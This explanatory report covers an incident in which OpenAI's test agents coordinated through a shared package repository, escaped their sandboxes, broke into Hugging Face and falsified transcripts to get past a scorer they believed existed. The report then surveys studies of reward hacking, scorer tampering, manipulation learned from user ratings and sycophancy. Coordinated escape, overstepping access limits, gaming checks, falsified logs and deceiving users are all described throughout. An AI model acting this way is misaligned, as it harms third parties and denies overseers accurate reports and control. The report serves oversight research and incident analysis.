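The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular security flaw to break into a piece of software, then retrieve a secret piece of data called the flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

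Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch it from Artifactory, a package repository (a store of ready-made software) that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory could download new packages from the internet, and many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

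The shared Artifactory repository was a reasonable way to avoid having thousands of sandboxes contact outside websites. But it also became an indirect channel out of every sandbox that used it, because agents could leave files there for one another and it could reach the internet on their behalf.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The message board began during training, when some tasks lacked something the agent needed. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and left a file in Artifactory during a failed attempt to get online through it. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload a protein database it needed. Other agents probing Artifactory found such notes and added their own.

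The shared credential let the agents write files without exploiting a security flaw. Later steps did rely on flaws. By 26 May, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over it.

OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, and agents set up a new message board there on 8 July. Two days later, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on a public web page and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also worked through an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account on another service. The evidence was therefore spread across the systems of at least four organisations.

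### The warnings and the responses

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening, according to its own report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no action at the time |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
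| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory out; the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control | OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| 7 July | None that OpenAI acted on | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent system had broken in | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
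| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights | About five and a half hours later, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' stored files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them | The companies connected their investigations, and OpenAI went public on 21 July |

The responders on 27 June had found the most important fact, that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a network scan may have looked like part of the test. Eight days later, the leaders of the outage response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Better links between logs would not have fixed this, because the 27 June responders worked for the same company and already knew how the agents were using Artifactory.

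OpenAI's July repair closed one route to the internet but left another open nearby. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt service failed. The earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and about three hours later an agent reached the internet by the other route. This is displacement, like Amaranth's move to ICE.

Rebuilding Artifactory also erased the messages but did not change the model that had learned to write them. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board was in use. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

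OpenAI and Hugging Face again came close to discovering the connection on 17 July, when OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. The evidence Hugging Face was gathering included the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, though it isn't clear whether Hugging Face had found that name by then. If it had, comparing evidence that day could have revealed the connection before 19 July, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Between the alert on 19 July and the shutdown hours later, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

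In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees and says it should have responded sooner to some early signals. A month later, in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) quoted a New York Times report based partly on internal emails. According to the report, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. If the report is accurate, some people at OpenAI knew about the gap in monitoring well before the agents used it.

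### What the agents wanted

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% took part. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join for that reason.

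Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. If the 93% counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags within hours of setting up the board. The agents had also read the published ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained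 through the intended flaw. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check.

OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so according to OpenAI, the attack did nothing to improve their scores. Unlike Amaranth's traders, these agents were wrong about how their payoff was calculated, and they spent days acting on that mistake.

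The mistake matters for monitoring that works back from surprisingly high scores, as SEBI worked back from Jane Street's profits. That method would have missed the attack because there was no unusually high score to start from. It would have worked much better against the simpler cheat of submitting the flags, since a sudden success on any of the 198 unsolved tasks would have stood out.

Similar signs may have appeared earlier. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks, or at least 269, cannot be solved through the intended flaw. Unless that estimate is too high, models must have found the flag by another route on at least 70 of these tasks, because all but 198 of the benchmark's tasks had been answered correctly at least once. A scorer that checks only the flag would count these as ordinary successes.

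Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn about the scorer. As with Jane Street's separate companies, their conduct would seem to make no sense to someone who checked each agent on its own.

### What each record left out

No single record was enough to explain the attack while it was happening.

| Record | What it could show | What it lacked |
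|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security alerts | Network scans and unusual use of access rights | The reason for them, and whether the test allowed them |
| Artifactory's files and logs | Messages, transfers and requests to outside websites | A separate identity for each agent |
| ExploitGym's scorer | Whether the flag was correct | How the agent had obtained it |
| Agents' transcripts | Actions and written reasoning | A monitor reading them during the tests |
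| Hugging Face's logs | More than 17,000 events from the attack | The identity of whoever ran the agents |

Artifactory's log came closest to covering the whole channel, but many agents shared one credential, so a search by user would have shown their activity under one name. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work in July. Agents then left messages in the rebuilt service without logging in, so it was still hard to tell them apart.

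Hugging Face detected the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several weak signals. The company then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually take days.

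Even so, Hugging Face could not say whose agents they were. In its disclosure, it guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. In fact, nobody had directed the attack, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that an AI agent was responsible but not where it had come from.

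The companies finally made the match because both sets of evidence included the stolen credentials, the name of the Artifactory server and the outside account where agents had stored files. No procedure existed for comparing the two sets, and OpenAI called Hugging Face because it had found credentials that Hugging Face needed to replace.

### The monitor that was not running

The transcripts offered the best chance of seeing the whole scheme. OpenAI already used reasoning monitors, models that read an agent's written reasoning and actions and flag misconduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but did not run on these tests.

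OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor would probably have found something, because the agents were generally open about their aims in their reasoning. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

Still, OpenAI made this estimate about its own product after the event. The estimate describes the system it had in late August, after investigators had used lessons from the incident to improve their monitoring for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which could be high in a test where every agent is supposed to be attacking something.

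The estimate is also more about when an alarm would have sounded than about what people would have done next. The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. An alarm exactly one day earlier would have given staff time to prevent that, although agents would already have reached the internet and rebuilt their message board. But on 27 June, two weeks before the extraction, OpenAI's staff received an alarm, traced it correctly and let the test continue.

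### Transcripts that agents had altered

The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts, so some worked on falsifying them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries about what the agent had run in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%). All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents that discussed the falsification in their reasoning wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators.

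OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding that agents had altered the transcripts the researchers reviewed, unless OpenAI's monitors use a different log.

The agents made little effort to change their written reasoning, which often revealed what they were doing to the rest of the record. This is fortunate, but an overseer should not depend on it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that subtler falsification would have been harder to find. They found no case of an agent using false entries to hide something important, but they could not rule it out.

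A transcript is therefore better evidence when an outside record confirms it, as the recipient's report of an order does in the Consolidated Audit Trail. Hugging Face's log provided such a record of the agents' actions on its servers. OpenAI's copy of the message board was less independent, because investigators collected it on 20 July, the day after agents gained control of a cluster that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

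Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity, and part of a transcript could disappear when its sandbox reset. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers had to reconstruct those times to work out which agent had influenced which, and they checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. They also looked for the agent that had written each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and estimated from this that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

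### The limits of the outside inquiry

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts on the third visit, some of them from the first set, and they revised their report substantially as a result.

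The inquiry's agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The inquiry did not cover the agents' activity in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident. It is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but because of these limits it does not confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings or of how its staff handled them.

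The researchers could not question the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They admit that while drafting they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

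A more unusual weakness was that the researchers relied on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. The researchers caught it overlooking a large amount of data, inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and describing another agent's deceptive act too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but are not confident that they would have. They checked what they could by hand, and say they could not have completed the inquiry in the time available without AI. The broad findings, such as the size of the message board, are probably more reliable than the details of any one agent's reasoning.

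### What OpenAI changed

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models' willingness to use forbidden methods on hard tasks had driven the intrusion, and its planned changes cover both problems.

The security changes are meant to close the indirect channel. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes. It is putting high-risk work in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, and it bars that work from reaching the internet directly or through another service. It will tighten restrictions on the services that sandboxes still share, or replace them.

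Reasoning monitors must now run on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release, the requirement covers every use with tools. Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

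The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful change for a case like that of 27 June, when the test continued by default after the alert. A test should now stop unless someone can show that the alert is false. However, OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its reasoning monitors, while the June alert came from a network security tool. The clearer rules it plans on when to escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a run would need to cover alerts from both.

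OpenAI is also training models to recognise a broken task and stop or ask for help, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. This could reduce the number of agents that look for another route. The company paused training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and by mid-August was still holding back its largest planned training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

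Nearly all of this happens inside OpenAI. It should make another escape less likely and help the company catch one sooner, but a future victim would still have no quick way to find out whose agents were in its systems.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a comparable account in September 2026 of four incidents in which its models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no coordination or attempt at concealment, so its monitors had a simpler problem than OpenAI's. The transcripts were still easy to misread. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the cases mainly as operational failures because the models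 had often written that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. New reasoning monitors that it tested on the transcripts missed the most serious case because the monitors accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing the fourth incident, which dated from January. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, and will have at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.

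## Tests of agents that raise their score by other routes

After OpenAI closed the route its agents had used to reach the internet and restarted its tests, the agents found a new one within hours. Unlike a single incident, experiments can show how common this behavior is and which protections work, because researchers choose which routes to a higher score to close and can repeat the same task hundreds of times.

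### Two routes and four levels of protection

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tests agents on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In each run, the agent got a fresh folder containing the data, a program that trains a model and a program that scores it, and could propose changes to any of these files.

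The agent could raise its score in two ways without building a better model. It could change the scoring program, or it could have the training program read the held-out data, which was reserved for the final test. To protect the scorer, the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy stored elsewhere, so the agent's edits had no effect. To protect the held-out data, they blocked the training program from opening those files. They ran the tasks with neither protection, with each one alone, and with both.

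To find out what had happened in a run, the researchers compared the score reported in the agent's folder with a true score from a separate reference program. They also checked whether the scoring program had changed, and logged which files the training program opened. If the two scores differed but nothing else looked wrong, they labelled the run inconclusive. In 240 unprotected runs with an agent that changed nothing, the two scores differed 11 times, and without this label each of those runs would have led to a false accusation.

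The table gives the share of runs in which each route worked. The scripted attacker tried both routes in every run, while the researchers asked the other agents only to improve the score.

| Protection | Scripted attacker: changing the scorer | Scripted attacker: reading test data | Other agents: either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scorer only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Data only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
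| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protecting one route therefore left the other completely open. The scripted attacker always tried both routes, so its results cannot show whether an agent would switch when one stopped working. The other agents tried to change the scorer in half of their runs but never tried to read the test data, even when their edits to the scorer no longer counted. Each run started afresh, so they couldn't learn from earlier failures.

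The 50% figure is a poor guide to current agents because the experiment used two small, old models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B. Atinafu and Cohen also counted any edit to the scoring program as an attempt, whatever the reason. Both models had the same rate, and each ran with two agent designs, so perhaps one design nearly always edited the scoring program and the other almost never did. The file log could also miss reads by a separate program that the training program started.

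Protecting the scorer increased the typical running time by 25% to 31%, because these agents kept changing files and triggering more checks. Protecting the data alone added a few percent at most. For the agent that changed nothing, both protections together added about 2%.

### What happens when a route closes

Displacement is easier to see when a model can learn from one attempt to the next. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model and scored its programs with a set of tests that had three known loopholes. By the end, the programs passed 86% of these tests but only 12% of a complete set not used in training. The pass rate on the complete set had peaked at 49% earlier in training, so the model got worse at the real task as its reward rose.

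The researchers also changed the scorer partway through training. When they closed some of the loopholes, the model switched to those that still earned reward. Rewarding only correct programs suppressed the cheating, but it quickly returned when the researchers restored the flawed tests.

Partial protection can still be worth having. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen models on longer tasks that offered several shortcuts. The best single protection, a stricter boundary around the scorer, cut the cheating rate by 41.5%, and restricting access to files cut it by 36.9%. All four protections together lowered it from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no effect on how often the models completed the task. Cheating was more common on harder versions of the same tasks, where honest work took longer but the shortcuts had not changed.

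More recent models are much better at finding what remains. In Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, researchers told strong agents to pass 102 computer tasks without doing them. They first moved the scorer to a separate sandbox that received only the agent's output. A weaker AI model then searched for ways to cheat, while another copy repaired each weakness it found, for up to 15 rounds. The success rates for Claude Opus 5 were:

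| State of the scorer | Agent could not read the scorer's code | Agent could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After repeated repairs | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The separate sandbox hardly helped against an agent that could read the scorer's code, because the agent could put the deception in its output. Much of the protection therefore came from keeping that code secret, which benchmarks with public code can't do. Repeated repair also worked better than collecting attacks first and fixing everything once, because the searching model could look for the next weakness after each repair. Fixing everything once left attacks with a 24.5% success rate even when the agent could not read the code. The agents were told to cheat, so these rates measure what they could do, and unprompted agents would presumably cheat less.

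*BenchShield* (2026) examined 314 runs that contained reward hacking and found more than one episode in 80 of them. The agents often did honest work first, so inspecting the task before the run or the answer afterwards could miss the cheating.

### A search tool that finds the answers

Some indirect channels are tools the agent is allowed to use. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study by the data company Scale AI, tested three search agents from Perplexity on three sets of exam-style questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents came across a copy of the test, with answers, on Hugging Face. In one case, an agent dropped its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

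When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. The US standards agency NIST later described this as a 15% drop in performance, which greatly overstates the effect. If the fall was 15 percentage points on 3% of the questions, it would lower the overall score by only about half a point, though that could still change the order of closely ranked models.

An agent that searches for the subject of a question is doing what an honest researcher would do, and it may find the answer key without looking for it. The same query may return a scientific paper or the key, and a monitor that logs only queries does not record which one the agent received. The answers are on a website outside the overseen system, often because a stranger has uploaded a copy. The owners of two of the benchmarks had restricted access to the originals, but those restrictions did not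 cover other people's copies.

Blocking one site is a weak defence. On two of the three benchmarks, scores also fell when Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than the test. Newer pages on other sites may therefore have contained answers, although some could have been legitimate sources. A better monitor would record the text that a search returns and compare it with the test questions.

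### The US and UK reviews

In late 2025, CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, searched its own transcripts for two kinds of cheating. One was solution contamination, in which an agent gets hold of information about the answer that it should not have. The other was grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scorer without doing the task. These are close to the two routes in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment. The successes that people confirmed were:

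| Tasks | What the models did | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hacking puzzles | Found a published answer online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| 498 software repairs | Read a later version of the code | o3: 2 |
| 498 software repairs | Passed the tests without a general fix | o4-mini: 5 |
| 15 attacks on a known software flaw | Caused the required effect without using that flaw | At least five models, on several tasks |

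On the software repair tasks, the highest rate at which agents raised their score by other routes was about 1%. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For instance, o4-mini edited the tests in eight cases, but this did not raise its score because the scorer restored the original tests before scoring.

CAISI used several AI models to read the transcripts. It intentionally had the first versions flag too much, then reduced the false alarms after people had checked what was flagged. The models were more reliable when they could compare a transcript with the intended solution. When they disagreed, the definition of cheating often needed to be refined. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. It also tested different models on different tasks, so the counts can't be used to rank the tested models.

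It now runs coding tests without internet access. Its hacking tests still allow agents to install software packages and visit approved sites, a reasonable compromise that leaves some risk. In the earlier tests, o3 used package installation to fetch a later version of the code it was supposed to repair, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a review of its own hacking tests. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Methods included searching for solutions online, attacking machines outside the test and probing the test software for answers.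 More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

These rates are minimums, because an AI monitor counted the attempts and probably missed some. They are not comparable with CAISI's table, which counts successes rather than attempts. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

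AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's test systems. A security alert caught the attempt, and no data leaked. OpenAI's agents had also persisted with an impossible task and ended up acting on someone else's computers.

Asking the models afterwards did not help much, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have thought it was allowed.

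### When a shortcut is good work

Reading a later version of some software to learn how its developers fixed a bug is often sensible, but it defeats the purpose of a test of whether an agent can fix the bug itself. The command log could be identical in both cases, much as the records of arbitrage and manipulation were in India.

NIST classifies these cases by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was cheating. This is the right way to decide whether a score is valid, but a poor way to decide whether an agent is untrustworthy, because an agent can violate an intention that nobody told it about.

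*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the difficulty in the data. Suppose a company wants to predict how much its customers will spend, and the same customers appear in both the training and test data. An agent can score well by looking up each customer's past spending. This is a good method if the company wants forecasts for existing customers, but it is useless for new ones.

In one of the researchers' three tasks, the agents could not change the scorer but could use a shortcut or ignore it. The researchers checked the result on a hidden test with no overlap. Across all three tasks, seven agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% for the task with repeated customers or their equivalent.

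The 57.1% includes more than deliberate cheating. The AI judges could count a run as reward hacking if its program did much worse on the hidden test, even when the code contained no obvious exploit. In half of the runs, the instructions also didn't say whether the method had to work on new data. Most agents recognised the shortcut, but they did not always question whether it was valid. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%.

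Rules can also be too strict. CAISI used to tell agents not to look up any information about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. Its new rule allows the download but forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. Another new rule requires agents to use the specified flaw, so causing the same effect in another way counts as failure. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms, because the AI models reading the transcripts had been judging agents by the old wording.

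### Instructions and a way to stop

How much instructions help varies widely. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written description, so a model could pass only by cheating. The table compares its results with those of Prasad and colleagues.

| Experiment | Model | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
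| *ImpossibleBench*, short programs | GPT-5 | Strictest wording instead of loosest | 92% | 1% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, large codebases | GPT-5 | Stricter wording | 66% | 54% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, large codebases | GPT-5 | Option to stop and call a person | 54% | 9% |
| *BAITBENCH* | GPT-5.4 | Rule against invalid shortcuts | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| *BAITBENCH* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same rule | 51.1% | 59.4% |
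| *BAITBENCH* | Average of seven | Same rule | 60.2% | 54.0% |

DeepSeek's increase could be due to chance, but the average improvement is small given that the rule named the kinds of shortcut to avoid. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they worked made no difference.

The results for large codebases suggest one reason. The strict wording told GPT-5 to stop if the tests were faulty, but the test setup made it continue for a fixed number of turns and kept telling it that it had failed. Cheating fell much further when GPT-5 could end the run, though this option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The *BAITBENCH* instructions also told agents never to stop and to keep improving the score.

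When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests avoided most of that loss, though they could still write programs that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested a way for agents to report faulty tasks. Together with other changes, it cut the combined rate of reward hacking and a related shortcut from 28.3% to 13.9%. Use of the shortcut alone rose from 6.9% to 9.4%, so some of the misconduct may have shifted to it. Of 154 runs in which an agent reported a fault, only two also involved reward hacking. The people running a test can also use the reports to find which tasks to repair before the next agent tries them.

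## Agents that influence the people who rate them

Most of the cheating in those tests left a trace on a computer, such as an edited scoring program or a search result containing the answer. An agent can also raise its reward by changing what its users believe, want or do. The only trace is then a conversation the agent was allowed to have, which no log marks as a breach. The agent's words are the trigger, their effect on the user is the link, and the target is the user's next action that counts as success, such as a thumbs-up, a purchase or a return visit.

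### Changing the audience

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this problem. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning its readers' tastes, or by changing its readership, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues consider the second method cheating because it changes the task.

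A learner may never discover the second method if its training rewards only immediate results. The researchers tested this with a small game in which cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. Constant cooperation therefore beats constant defection by half a point a round, but a learner trained only on the current round should defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did. The researchers then added an outer training loop that ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, large groups often cooperated, although the points for each round had not changed.

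In the simulated news service, seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner, but they also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Above 60% accuracy, they changed their readers more than equally accurate recommenders trained without the outer loop.

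Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how strong it is in real life. It does show that a company could encourage this behaviour by changing only the training method. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own influence. This worked in the small game but not very well in the news service.

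### A model that singles out 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The chat model already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all conversations at the start. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned the following:

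| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Encourage the drug use, theft or violence that the user was already considering |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with whatever view the question implied |

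The third case is a feedback loop through the user's actions in the world. The model's advice leads a user to try smoking, the user enjoys it at first, and their good mood leads them to give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

Not everyone rewards bad advice, so only some users in the therapy conversations were designed to be easy to sway. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background details. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

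This would hardly show up in an average. Suppose the model gives harmful advice to 80% of the susceptible users and to nobody else, so that 1.6% of all conversations contain harmful advice. A reviewer who reads 20 conversations at random then has a 72% chance of seeing none of it. Average approval would go up because the susceptible users are pleased.

Standard tests can do even worse than random reading, because their questions may lack the personal details that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users who need an honest answer). The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

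The researchers' remedies were disappointing. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made the model look better on the tests but did little to stop the harmful advice. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This new behaviour, an example of displacement, is harder to catch because a user who never books a ticket won't later find it missing.

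All of these users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour. But the 2% result means there wouldn't have to be many.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

A company might train a model to win over an audience without asking anyone for a rating. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then favoured the winning message, and in one version it also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful. Results for that version were:

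| Task | Model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

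Deception rose in five of the six cases and nearly tripled in one. However, the paper's headline figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, make the sales result look worse than it is. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 14% is a relative increase, from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches.

Deception on that scale also can't account for most of the extra sales. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, Llama would have gained only about 0.3 of its 5.9 points. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for the researchers' AI checker to flag. Real people also chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou did not test whether the descriptions gave those people false beliefs about the products.

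### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

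OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI had the following evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
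| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI went with the users' verdict and later called this the wrong decision.

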